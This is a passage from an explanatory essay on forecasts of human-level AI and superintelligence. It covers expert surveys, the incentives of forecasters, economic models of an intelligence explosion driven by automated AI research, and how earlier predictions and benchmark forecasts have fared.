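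These nine forecasts don't all answer the same question. Altman's date is for superintelligence, while Karpathy's is for something much closer to LEAP's AGI. Amodei's "as early as 2026" is the early end of a range, so it is closer to the year by which he sees a 10% chance of arrival than to the year by which he sees a 50% chance. He could say it and still think 2035 more likely.

Anthropic later made a firmer prediction, that powerful AI would probably arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, but says it could have been more precise and included intermediate milestones. The post then works out what would have to happen before 2027 for the prediction to come true, and concludes that the prediction is probably wrong.

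OpenAI's best-known date, March 2028, is its target for building an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. Meeting the target would bring OpenAI close to SAR, depending on how much the system could do without people. But a company can set a target that it thinks it has much less than an even chance of meeting.

Hinton and Bengio changed their forecasts most, from decades or more to ranges that began a few years away. They gave their new ranges in May and July 2023, between the two ESPAI rounds over which the 50% date moved 13 years earlier. Musk has moved his date both earlier and later, and one date he forecast, the end of 2025, has already passed.

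After METR's report, more people revised their views in public. On 19 November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts now say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. "May arrive as soon as" again describes the early end of a range, which is compatible with a 50% date well into the 2030s.

### Inside knowledge, money and selection

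People who work at frontier companies know things that other forecasters do not. METR's report is the best evidence of this so far, since the acceleration is hard to see without unreleased models' scores. Peter Wildeford, another forecaster, made the same point in a reply that thezvi quotes. He added that the companies get more out of the same models because they run them with vastly more computing power than ordinary users can.

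Inside knowledge is most useful for forecasting the next few months. A researcher who has seen a model in training knows roughly what her company will be able to release in that time. She has much less of an advantage in judging whether AI will soon run a research programme without people, because nobody has seen that happen. Her knowledge also covers only the part of the economy where AI has the most data and money and the most willing users.

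Company leaders have an incentive to give early dates, which make their companies look valuable to investors and exciting to recruits. Anthropic was planning to go public in the same month as METR's report, in what could be the largest initial offering of shares ever. But hype alone doesn't explain its conduct in August, when it told the public about a smaller speed-up than its private report suggested. It also had reasons to do that, since a larger speed-up could take it past a threshold in its own safety policy and would show competitors what was possible.

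METR had less to gain. It relies on donations and does not accept payment for evaluations, though companies give it free access and computing credits. It depends on their goodwill for future access, which gives it some reason to avoid conclusions they would strongly dispute.

The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, but it campaigns for a pause, and an early date makes a pause more urgent. It is somewhat reassuring that the project moved its dates later during 2025, even though this weakened its case and made the title of its own scenario, AI 2027, look premature.

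Sceptics have interests too. LeCun has founded a company that is developing a different kind of AI, and Marcus has spent years arguing publicly that current methods will fall short. Hinton's forecast is the hardest to attribute to financial interest. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and around the same time he moved his forecast much earlier.

Selection is probably a larger source of bias here than dishonesty. Like the AGI conference participants in Müller and Bostrom's poll, people who start AI companies, join them or write scenarios about AI are likely to have already expected human-level AI soon. LEAP found no such difference between industry staff and its other experts, but few of its panelists worked at the largest AI companies. Reporters also choose whom to quote, and a forecast that has just moved to 2027 makes a better headline than one that is still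 at 2045.

METR's evidence comes from a single company that invited it in, and a company whose AI was contributing little to its research would have had less reason to do so. This is a serious problem for treating the estimate as typical of the industry, where the pace may be closer to 1.4x. It is less serious for the AI Futures forecast, which requires only one company to reach the predicted milestone.

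## From human-level AI to superintelligence

Most of the forecasts so far cover only human-level AI or the automation of AI research. Forecasters usually treat superintelligence as a later step and ask how many years after human-level AI it would arrive. They do so because the best-known argument for expecting superintelligence is that human-level AI would lead to it. Machines that can do everything people do can also do AI research, so they could build better machines, which could then build even better ones.

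The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, writing that if an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence ...". Researchers now question whether this would happen, and they define the term differently. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is possible only in a mathematical model. They mostly study a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster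 even if nobody adds researchers or computing power.

### What the 2012–13 respondents expected

Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. They then asked how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years of that point, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
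|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% |
| All, median | 10% | 75% |
| All, mean | 19% | 62% |

Participants in the AGI conferences again shifted the headline figure towards their own view. The other three groups had medians between 50% and 60%, so the median of their 98 combined replies must also lie in that range. Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, but the most-cited researchers gave that only an even chance.

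Respondents also disagreed widely. The 30-year answers had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, higher than the 29 or so expected if answers were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Many people must therefore have answered near one end of the scale or the other, so the 75% figure doesn't represent either group well.

The question sets a lower standard than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers "virtually all domains", because a machine could surpass every human in most professions and still be poor at the rest.

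### Combining the two answers

The poll gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. Multiplying them gives the chance that both happen on time:

0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375

So the answers imply at least a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070. The TOP100 figures (50% for HLMI by 2050, and 50% for superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI) imply at least 25% by 2080. Both are minimums because they leave out cases where HLMI arrives later but superintelligence follows sooner. The 2070 figure, for example, excludes HLMI in 2050 followed by superintelligence in 2065.

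The multiplication assumes that the length of the interval does not depend on when HLMI arrives, but it might. If HLMI comes early because AI research turns out to be easier than expected, the next step will probably be easier too, and 37.5% is too low. If HLMI comes early only because a company uses an enormous amount of computing power, the systems that follow may have to wait for more chips, and 37.5% could be too high. The result also combines medians from separate questions, which is only approximately valid.

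Calculating a 50% date for superintelligence requires the whole range of forecasts for both the HLMI date and the interval between HLMI and superintelligence. Adding 30 years to the HLMI date, which gives 2070, would be right if everyone were certain that the interval would last exactly 30 years. But Müller and Bostrom chose the 30 years themselves, and respondents said only how likely superintelligence was to follow within that time. The table below spreads the probability evenly between the published points and counts only superintelligence that follows within 30 years of HLMI.

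| | All respondents | TOP100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% date for HLMI, plus 30 years | 2070 | 2080 |
| Chance that HLMI arrives by its 50% date and superintelligence within 30 years of it | 37.5% | 25% |
| Chance that HLMI arrives later but superintelligence still comes by 2070 or 2080 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Total | about 51% | about 39% |

For the whole sample, the shortcut happens to give a year by which superintelligence has close to a 50% chance. For the TOP100 group, the chance is only about 39%. Counting transitions that take longer than 30 years would raise both probabilities, but the questionnaire did not cover them.

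### The ESPAI questions

AI Impacts has put three questions about an intelligence explosion to its respondents, giving each person only one of them. Grace and colleagues report the medians for the first three rounds:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | About even (41–60%) | About even | About even |
| Will global technological progress speed up dramatically within 2 and 30 years of HLMI? | 20% and 80% | 20% and 80% | 20% and 80% |
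| Will AI be vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 and 30 years of HLMI? | 10% and 50% | 10% and 60% | 10% and 60% |

The argument in the first question is that AI which does nearly all research and development will speed up further progress, including its own, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Of the 299 people who assessed the argument in 2023, 29% thought it likely or quite likely to be right, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, according to AI Impacts. The median answer was "about even", but it would have been "unlikely" if about ten people had moved from the first answer to the second.

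Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their 50% date for HLMI from 2061 to 2047, but their view of what would follow hardly changed. Their median probability of vastly superhuman AI within 30 years of HLMI rose from 50% to 60%. Their 2016 answers therefore implied at least a 25% chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2091 (0.5 × 0.5), and their 2023 answers implied at least a 30% chance by 2077 (0.5 × 0.6).

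Respondents also thought a dramatic technological speed-up was more likely than vastly superhuman AI. Large numbers of machines no better than good human researchers might produce such a speed-up without being vastly superhuman.

There is less evidence on more recent opinion. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most interviewees expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. This difference could be due to inside knowledge at the companies or the type of person who joins them, and 25 interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

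In another 2025 study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

The Cybernews poll of October 2026 asked when AGI and superintelligence would arrive, rather than how long the gap between them would be. Playtech reports that 5.9% of respondents, about six people, thought superintelligence already existed, while 23 thought AGI did. Most of those 23 therefore seem to believe that AGI exists but superintelligence does not yet. Another 20.6% of respondents expected superintelligence in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25.

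### Why the interval could be short

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years. The companies also already own enough hardware to run a huge artificial workforce. OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word), and an AI model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher a day:

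10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million to account for uncertainty. Frontier AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that AI with expert research skills would cost no more to run than today's models.

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with an equation from the economics of innovation, in which A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research effort:

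growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, research effort E grows in proportion to software quality A, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

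Estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the first nine take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's progress at the present rate would take about five weeks.

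The result changes a great deal with the inputs. The first row below is Chan and colleagues' case, and the others apply the same equation to different values:

| λ | β | r | Pace of software progress after full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | Ten times today's after 17 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | Ten times today's after about 32 months |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | Stays at today's pace |
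| 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.80 | About 30% of today's after six years |

The last row is a real possibility, because two of Ho and Whitfill's three 90% intervals for r include values below 1 (the lower bounds for the three areas are 0.73, 0.38 and 1.07). The first row's λ of 1.40 may be too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' own warning that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. As they point out, a likely reason for an overestimate is that computing power grew alongside the research workforce, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. However, most estimates omit improvements made after a model's initial training, which would raise r.

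The equation also can't be extrapolated very far. In the first row, software quality becomes infinite after about 19 months, less than two months after progress reaches ten times its present speed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real limits would take effect long before then.

A tenfold pace of progress also does not guarantee superintelligence. Nine doublings would make software 512 times as good and take about 40 months at today's rate. Nobody knows whether that much improvement would turn an automated researcher into a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains.

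Tom Davidson, another co-author, has worked on this problem for longer. Cunningham and colleagues describe his 2023 framework, which centres on computing power, as an early formal model of how fast AI would advance. He also built the simpler model behind one of the 2027 dates that Lifland and colleagues give. Its condition, that software progress alone can sustain an explosion, roughly means that r stays above 1. A forecaster who is unsure whether r will stay above 1 should give substantial probability both to an interval of a year or two and to a much longer one, rather than simply pick a moderate interval.

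In a newer paper with three co-authors, Davidson added hardware research to the loop. Chan and colleagues report that automating both hardware and software could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate, as long as automation spreads fast enough. The result is theoretical, and there is little data on which tasks those would be.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

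Chan and colleagues' calculation begins after AI has taken over all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues look at the present, when people still do much of the work, and ask whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a larger improvement next time. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

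They set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the third quantity at 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to raise a company's research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise research effort by that much.

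The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain in engineers' productivity raises total research effort by less than the same amount. The engineers were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

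The threshold is as uncertain as the estimated gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues list a more recent study in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. But if the engineers were only twice as productive, the gain would fall to about 4%, and the loop would be too weak under either rate of efficiency growth.

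An average since early 2025 also hides how much the latest models add. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which is consistent with a stronger feedback loop but doesn't show that the acceleration would continue if the company stopped adding chips and staff.

### Why the interval could be long

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a larger artificial workforce would have to share it. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work outside its final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, this limit matters much less. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.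 Training also takes time, and one run can last three months or more, however quickly the researchers think.

Progress can also stall when AI speeds up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that runs two processes, each using half of its computing power. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the system still needs 50.5% of the original computing power, so it becomes only about twice as efficient overall. Further work on the same process achieves almost nothing until the other one improves. They expect progress to come in spurts like this because AI is likely to help most where it can check results easily.

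Because of the same unevenness, an intelligence explosion might not immediately produce superintelligence. The explosion requires only that AI keep getting better at improving AI. Programming and mathematics provide quick, clear feedback, while biology often requires slow and expensive experiments. AI could therefore become superhuman at designing algorithms years before it surpassed people in virtually all domains, and even before it met ESPAI's definition of HLMI, which includes every physical task. An interval measured from HLMI would then leave out the period of fastest progress.

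Deployment also limits the loop. A company can use its own models for research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them, but it needs revenue and investment to buy more chips, and data centres to house them. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They add that even small obstacles to releasing models would slow revenue growth, and therefore the growth of computing power.

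Most effects on everyday work also depend on deployment. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that it will take under three years to go from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them, and a 50% chance that it will take under ten. If the software loop is as fast as in Chan and colleagues' central case, superintelligence could arrive while most offices are still adopting human-level systems.

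## How earlier forecasts turned out

The dates in the oldest forecasts of human-level AI passed decades ago, and the best-known forecasts were far too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

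Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down these and other early predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and read them in context. He found that AI hype peaked from 1956 to 1973, but that people often exaggerate how extreme it was. For example, a 1970 *Life* magazine article quotes Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said so, a researcher who had spent time with the reporter said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context, and the article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong.

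Muehlhauser also defends Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to remain relatively better at jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. But Simon was explaining which jobs it would still pay to give to people, and he said plainly that machines would be technically able to do all of them by 1980. That forecast was wrong, although it was not about HLMI in ESPAI's sense, which also requires machines to be cheaper than people.

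Michie's 1972 poll is a better record of what researchers of the time believed, because 63 people answered the same question. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three-quarters of them could still be right. The 50-year predictions reached their date in 2022, so 37 of the 63 were too optimistic, unless one counts today's systems as intelligent at adult human level. The other 26 may yet be right. These counts come from *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of the AI researcher Kaj Sotala.

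Researchers in general were less optimistic than the field's founders. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 saw human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the second boom, in the early 1980s, focused mostly on programs for narrow commercial tasks. In 1977 John McCarthy, who had once hoped to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, said it would take "five to 500 years".

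### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the median expert's date if it combined several experts' views. Michie's poll therefore counted as one prediction, although its respondents outnumbered the database's other predictions from before 1980 (Grace counts eleven).

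Armstrong and Sotala reported four main results:

- Experts disagreed widely, and predictions fifty years apart were common.
- 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%).
- Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their time horizons looked much like those of the rest.
- People did not tend to predict that AI would arrive just in time to save their own lives. Of 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

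They concluded that experts added nothing to the accuracy of such predictions, and gave a theoretical reason to expect this. Research on expert judgement has found that people become good at tasks that repeat, can be broken into parts and give quick feedback. Someone who predicts the date of human-level AI may wait a whole career to learn whether the prediction was accurate.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace explained it in 2016 in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The database did not record who was an expert. It recorded the method behind each prediction, and one option was "expert authority", meaning that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry, the same as the supposed number of experts.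 An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted an AI researcher could count as an expert. Some people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups.

Differences between the groups appeared when Armstrong regrouped the predictions by occupation. The last column below comes from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which uses an edited version of the same database.

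| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

This corrects the claim that experts and non-experts give the same dates, but it doesn't show that experts are more accurate. Ten years after the correction, Sarma and colleagues still quote the original finding that expert predictions are "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts, without mentioning the error.

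After the regrouping, predictions still clustered about twenty years ahead, except among "others". However, AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds only weak evidence of a preference for about 20 years, and little sign that bias causes it. People who expect AI soon are also more likely to say so in public, which would skew a database of public statements toward short horizons. Short horizons are also to be expected among the failed predictions, since a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had come by then.

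A stronger reason for suspicion is that, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away. If people had been counting down to a fixed date, the later predictions should have put it fewer years away. In the ESPAI surveys, by contrast, the horizon for HLMI shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in the latest survey. That latest figure falls inside Armstrong and Sotala's window, but the horizon has not stayed there for decades.

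### The 2016 survey's milestones

ESPAI covers narrow tasks as well as HLMI, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Levermore (2023) reviewed 32 milestones from the 2016 round. He used the median years by which respondents gave each one a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible to estimate that researchers had expected about nine by February 2023. He judged that ten had been met. He gave a range of 7 to 15 for that count because some milestones are open to interpretation and companies may not have announced everything they could do.

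He scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability of an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. If they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored about 0.27, and if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, 0.29. On this evidence their overall sense of pace was good.

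The researchers were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored about 0.22, almost as well as they did. Of the eight milestones they had given at least a 50% chance of happening by then, four had happened, including beating the best poker players. Computers could not yet fold laundry as well as people, win at *Angry Birds* or learn Atari games in twenty minutes. Six of the other 24 milestones had come early, including writing good Python code and answering open-ended questions. Levermore concluded that progress had been faster than expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics. His method rounds probabilities down, which probably makes the researchers look somewhat worse than they were.

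Levermore judged the milestones in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, and marked "high marks for a high school essay" as not yet achieved. The forecast probability reaches 50% in 2026 for 15 of the 32 milestones, so a new check would be much more informative.

### Benchmarks since 2022

Forecasts made after 2022 were less accurate, almost always because they expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast AI progress, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that could be settled by mid-2025.

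The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored well above forecasters' expectations on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki (2026), superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, and experts had assigned 24.6%.

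These forecasts quickly went out of date. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, less than six months after the tournament ended. Sarma and colleagues note that it scored 86.4% on the MMLU benchmark, close to human experts' 90%, while GPT-3 had scored about 43% in 2020.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists the tournament participants' dates for advanced AI as 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. The superforecasters had also underestimated progress on benchmarks by more than the experts had. This is at most weak evidence for the earlier date, because only a few dozen people answered and the benchmarks test much less than advanced AI would require.

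LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, has produced newer forecasts. Todd, who joined in August 2025, compared some of them, and his own, with what had happened by October 2026. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders expected progress a little too soon. He suggests that readers could have done well by expecting whatever leaders said would happen in six months to take six to 18 months.

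| Subject | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI's 2016 milestones | About 9 of 32 | February 2023 | 10 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd 32%; most panelists lower | End of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd 23%; panel averages lower | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | End of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
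| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists about 4% | End of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters $90 billion | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Todd writes that in April AI had already reached the panel's forecast for the end of 2026. According to the institute's own account, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, however, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. That passed the public's median forecast but was 18 minutes short of the experts' and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'.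 The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts still look too low, since the record had stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April and more than seven months of the year remained.

The 94% score on FrontierMath comes from not quite the same test that panelists had in mind, because Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected errors affecting 42% of its problems in June 2026. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues recount that the mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. But the 40% score at the end of 2025 came before the correction and was already above Todd's forecast for the end of 2026.

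Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period, the same pace takes it from 10% to 20% in another period of the same length. A forecaster who expects the score to rise by two points each period will be far too low by the middle of the scale.

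The misses in the table are not independent evidence, because the same few models produced the high scores in mathematics and programming and brought in much of the revenue. A forecaster who misjudged the general trend would have missed on all of them. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss after seeing the outcomes. The 2022 tournament avoids that problem because its organisers wrote the questions in advance, and it ranked superforecasters and experts in the same order.

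Not every forecast was too low. Todd expected frontier AI companies to reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. He now thinks this may have been too optimistic, though it is within the range he gave.

### A famous open problem

According to Todd, researchers in ESPAI's December 2024 round gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054. The survey question listed the Millennium Prize problems as an example. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved one of them, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

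If the proof is right, the event came 28 years before the researchers' 50% date. But Todd notes that nobody has formally validated it, which could take several years. He also writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, but the *Economist* headline he links to says only that OpenAI *claims* to have solved them. The Next Web reported that month, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, that OpenAI says any of its results that lack a machine-checked proof could contain errors. For now the 2054 forecast looks much too late, but nobody can score it yet.

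Even a valid proof would not strictly contradict the forecast. Suppose a researcher in December 2024 gave an even chance of success within 30 years and thought the risk was the same every year. She would have given the 21 months to September 2026 a probability of

1 − 0.5^(1.75/30) ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. An event with a 4% chance is a surprise, and it should make her doubt her view of AI's mathematical ability, but such events do happen.

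Armstrong and Sotala had warned about this kind of forecast. They distinguished between progress that takes only steady work, which people predict fairly well, and progress that depends on a new insight. They used an unsolved problem in mathematics as an example of the second, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when one will be solved. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted rapid progress of this kind, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

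### Forecasts that were too fast

Several forecasts by well-known people expired without coming true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years
- Dario Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
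- Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The only success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site's operators are anonymous and use language models to check their verdicts. Five famous predictions are also far too few to estimate anyone's accuracy, so the individual cases are more useful than the score.

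Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Ledger counts this as wrong because the number of American radiologists rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The increase shows that his advice was bad, since hospitals still needed radiologists, but it doesn't show whether software had become better at reading scans, which is what he predicted. The number could have risen even if he was right about that, because radiologists do more than read scans, and doctors may order more scans if software makes them cheaper to read.

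Amodei's forecast is hard to score because the result depends on whose code counts. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Observer, 2026). Anthropic's later *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a lower figure, over 80% of the code the company merged in May. By that figure, the forecast had probably not come true even at Anthropic, which uses AI far more heavily than most employers of programmers.

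Altman's prediction was partly right. According to Observer, companies launched many agents in 2025, but consumers mostly ignored them. OpenAI's shopping agent, for example, had disappointing results in a trial with Walmart. Agents for research and coding, however, improved greatly. Musk's prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading.

Predictions that are still open may be just as hard to grade. Anthropic expects AI with the intellectual ability of Nobel laureates by late 2026 or early 2027. One reader commenting on jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of dated forecasts, takes this to mean that AI will do tasks that take a laureate hours or days, rather than make discoveries that take years. If nobody settles the meaning beforehand, both the company and its critics will be able to claim they were right.

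*AI 2027* gave far more detail than any of these, so it is easier to check. In February 2026 its authors graded the first year and found that progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer. Todd puts the figure at 70% to 90%, citing a more recent update from the group. The scenario covers 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At two-thirds of that pace, its events would finish in the spring of 2029, and at 90%, in the spring of 2028.

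The authors graded their own work, and large differences are lost in a single figure for overall pace, since revenue was well ahead of the scenario. Todd still considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It was faster than most of its authors' median forecasts, so they should have expected actual progress to be somewhat slower, roughly as it was.

### From benchmarks to AGI dates

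The recent record is fairly good evidence that, since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated progress on tests that a computer can mark. There are several reasons not to shorten every AGI date in proportion.

Benchmarks measure the part of a job that is easiest to test, so models can improve on them without much effect on the economy. Todd says that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though models reached the levels forecast for mathematics and coding years early. This success is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it appears, because predicting that the economy will carry on as before is easier than predicting a test score. National totals may also hide some early effects. Observer cites an unemployment rate of 5.7% among recent American college graduates at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% for all workers, but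 does not show that AI caused the difference.

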